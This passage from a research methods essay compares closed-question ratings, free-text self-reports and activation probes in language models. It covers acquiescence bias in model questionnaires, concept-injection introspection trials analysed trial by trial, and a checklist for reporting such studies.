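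The two kinds of self-report agree fairly well on calm, at 0.60. However, the next two rows show that the reports hardly distinguish calm from focus, and the last row shows that the rating has little to do with the probe. A researcher who measured only calm, and only through self-report, would miss both problems.

*Don't Ask* comes close to a real matrix but has no free text. The researchers compared ratings and probe scores for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models, with 100 conversations each. They took all four probe scores at the start of the model's answer. The rating was most strongly associated with its own probe in only 9 of 32 combinations of model and state. Ratings of different states correlated with one another at 0.23 on average, whereas the probe scores before the question correlated at −0.10, so the ratings shared something that the probed states did not.

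These results weaken the earlier evidence from Martorell and Bianchi's study of 40 conversations, in which Llama 3.1 8B's wellbeing ratings followed the wellbeing probe almost perfectly. In the larger study, the same model's wellbeing ratings had an association of 0.77 with the interest probe and only 0.10 with the wellbeing probe. Studying one state at a time can't reveal that a model's ratings for one state follow the probe for another.

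Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. Agreement between very similar methods shows reliability, while agreement between very different methods is evidence of validity. Closed and open questions to the same model are fairly similar methods, because the same network produces both answers, usually from the same conversation. A probe or a count of the model's behaviour is a more independent check.

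A tendency to answer towards one end of a scale is a clear example of a shared error. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave personality questionnaires to 56 models and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. Some items point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool", and people who agree with one tend to disagree with the other. For neuroticism, people's average scores on the two kinds of item correlated at −0.82. Among the models, the correlation was +0.68. Some models gave higher numbers than others, whatever the question.

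If F is the average answer to items worded towards the trait, R is the average answer to items worded against it and m is the midpoint of the scale, then

trait = m + (F − R) / 2

bias = (F + R) / 2 − m

Suppose a model averages 4.2 on the items about worrying and 3.8 on those about keeping cool, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its trait score is 3.2, close to the midpoint, and its bias is 1.0. A researcher who asked only about worrying would have called the model anxious. Meyer and colleagues attribute 81–90% of the variation between models to this bias, compared with 9–16% of the variation between people. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones but still showed some bias. The study concerns lasting traits, so the figures may differ for reports about a current state. The same check works for any rating with a natural opposite.

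Changing the wording removes only some shared errors. Plisiecki and colleagues wrote three versions of their questionnaire with no text in common. Scores for the same dimension correlated at 0.84 across versions, and scores for different dimensions at 0.27. This is good evidence that the answers reflect something more general than reactions to particular sentences. But all three versions asked models to rate statements about themselves, so a flattering self-description learned in training would affect the scores on each one.

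A language model that codes the free text can add another shared error. In Contreras's study, self-reports of responsiveness agreed with model judges much more than with people. This agreement remained after he controlled for the length, formatting and enthusiasm of the replies the judges had rated. Combining several model judges might not help, because they may share the same idea of a good assistant.

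### When the reports agree or disagree

Totals don't show whether the two formats succeed on the same trials. In the worked comparison, suppose the trials divide as follows:

| Closed question | Free text | Injected trials | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Mentions the thought | 22 | 1 |
| Yes | Doesn't mention it | 38 | 19 |
| No | Mentions the thought | 3 | 0 |
| No | Doesn't mention it | 37 | 80 |

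If the results in the two formats had been unrelated on injected trials, we would expect the model to report the thought in both formats on about 15 of them, but it did so on 22. Differences between concepts could explain some of the surplus. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Gemma 3 27B detected 55 of 500 concepts at least 90% of the time and never detected 63. A concept it often detected, such as "garlic", may produce a report in both formats, while one it never detected, such as "mirrors", may produce a report in neither. Researchers should therefore also compare the formats separately for each concept.

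**Both report the state.** This outcome is the best evidence of the four, since it occurs on 22 injected trials and only one control. But the text may have suggested the same answer to both questions. In one of Szeider's examples, Claude Opus 4.5's label went from "frustrated" to "cautiously optimistic" after the relief tool, and its rating fell from 5 to 3. Both reports indicated an improvement, but nothing had improved. The next step is to change the activations while the text stays fixed, and then do the reverse, as when checking a self-report against an activation reader.

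**The model reports the injection only when asked the closed question.** It may be biased towards answering "yes", as in the experiments of Hahami and colleagues. It may also have noticed something but left it out of the open reply, because the question didn't prompt it to mention it or because it ran out of space. In the table, this pattern is twice as common on injected trials as on controls. A bias that is equal on both can't explain that difference, but a bias caused by the injection could. If the model shows no such bias on unrelated questions under the same injection, asking where the injection occurred can test whether it has more specific information. Allowing a longer reply can test whether the first reply was too short, and asking a more specific open question can test whether the first question was too vague.

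**The model reports the injection only in free text.** The injection may have put the concept's name into the reply directly, which is why Hahami and colleagues avoided asking models to name concepts. Coders should check whether the model claimed to detect an injection before it named the concept, and the researcher should count how often the same concept appears in replies to an unrelated request.

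The wording of the closed question may also be at fault. When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accurately described the injection and asked Qwen about it, with no further document, its accuracy was 50.1%, against 50% for guessing. When they asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient, its accuracy was 68%. A "no" may therefore mean only that the model didn't connect the question's description with its own state. Trying several closed wordings on new trials would test this.

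If neither format reports the injected concept, the manipulation may have failed, or the model may have the information but be unable or unwilling to express it. The researcher can check whether the concept is present with a probe validated on other trials. The logits, including those at middle layers, may also show a signal that the sampled answers miss, as they did for Qwen. If there is no sign of the concept anywhere, the researcher should try a stronger injection or another layer before concluding that the model can't report it.

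When two methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske also consider that the trait may not be a single thing. A rating of "calm" might mean an absence of distress, while "calm" in free text might describe a tone of writing. If each report predicts a different measurement, the researcher should split the state into two and test them separately, rather than decide which report was right.

### A reporting checklist

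A study that compares the formats should report:

- the exact claim, the ground truth and how the researchers checked that the manipulation worked
- the model version, the date, the temperature and the full text of every prompt
- whether each question had its own copy of the conversation and, if not, the results for each order
- the number of trials with and without the state, in total and for each concept
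- hits and false positives for each format as counts, with intervals, before any summary score
- the score the researchers chose in advance to compare the formats, and how common they expect the state to be in use
- whether closed answers came from sampled text or logits and, for logits, the share of probability on the permitted labels
- the coding rules, the agreement between coders and the error rates of any model judge in each condition
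- mentions, denials, silence and unusable replies as separate categories
- the four combinations of answers, counted trial by trial
- the results of the yes-bias, wording, input-only and observer controls that the claim requires
- every wording and format the researchers tried, including those that didn't work
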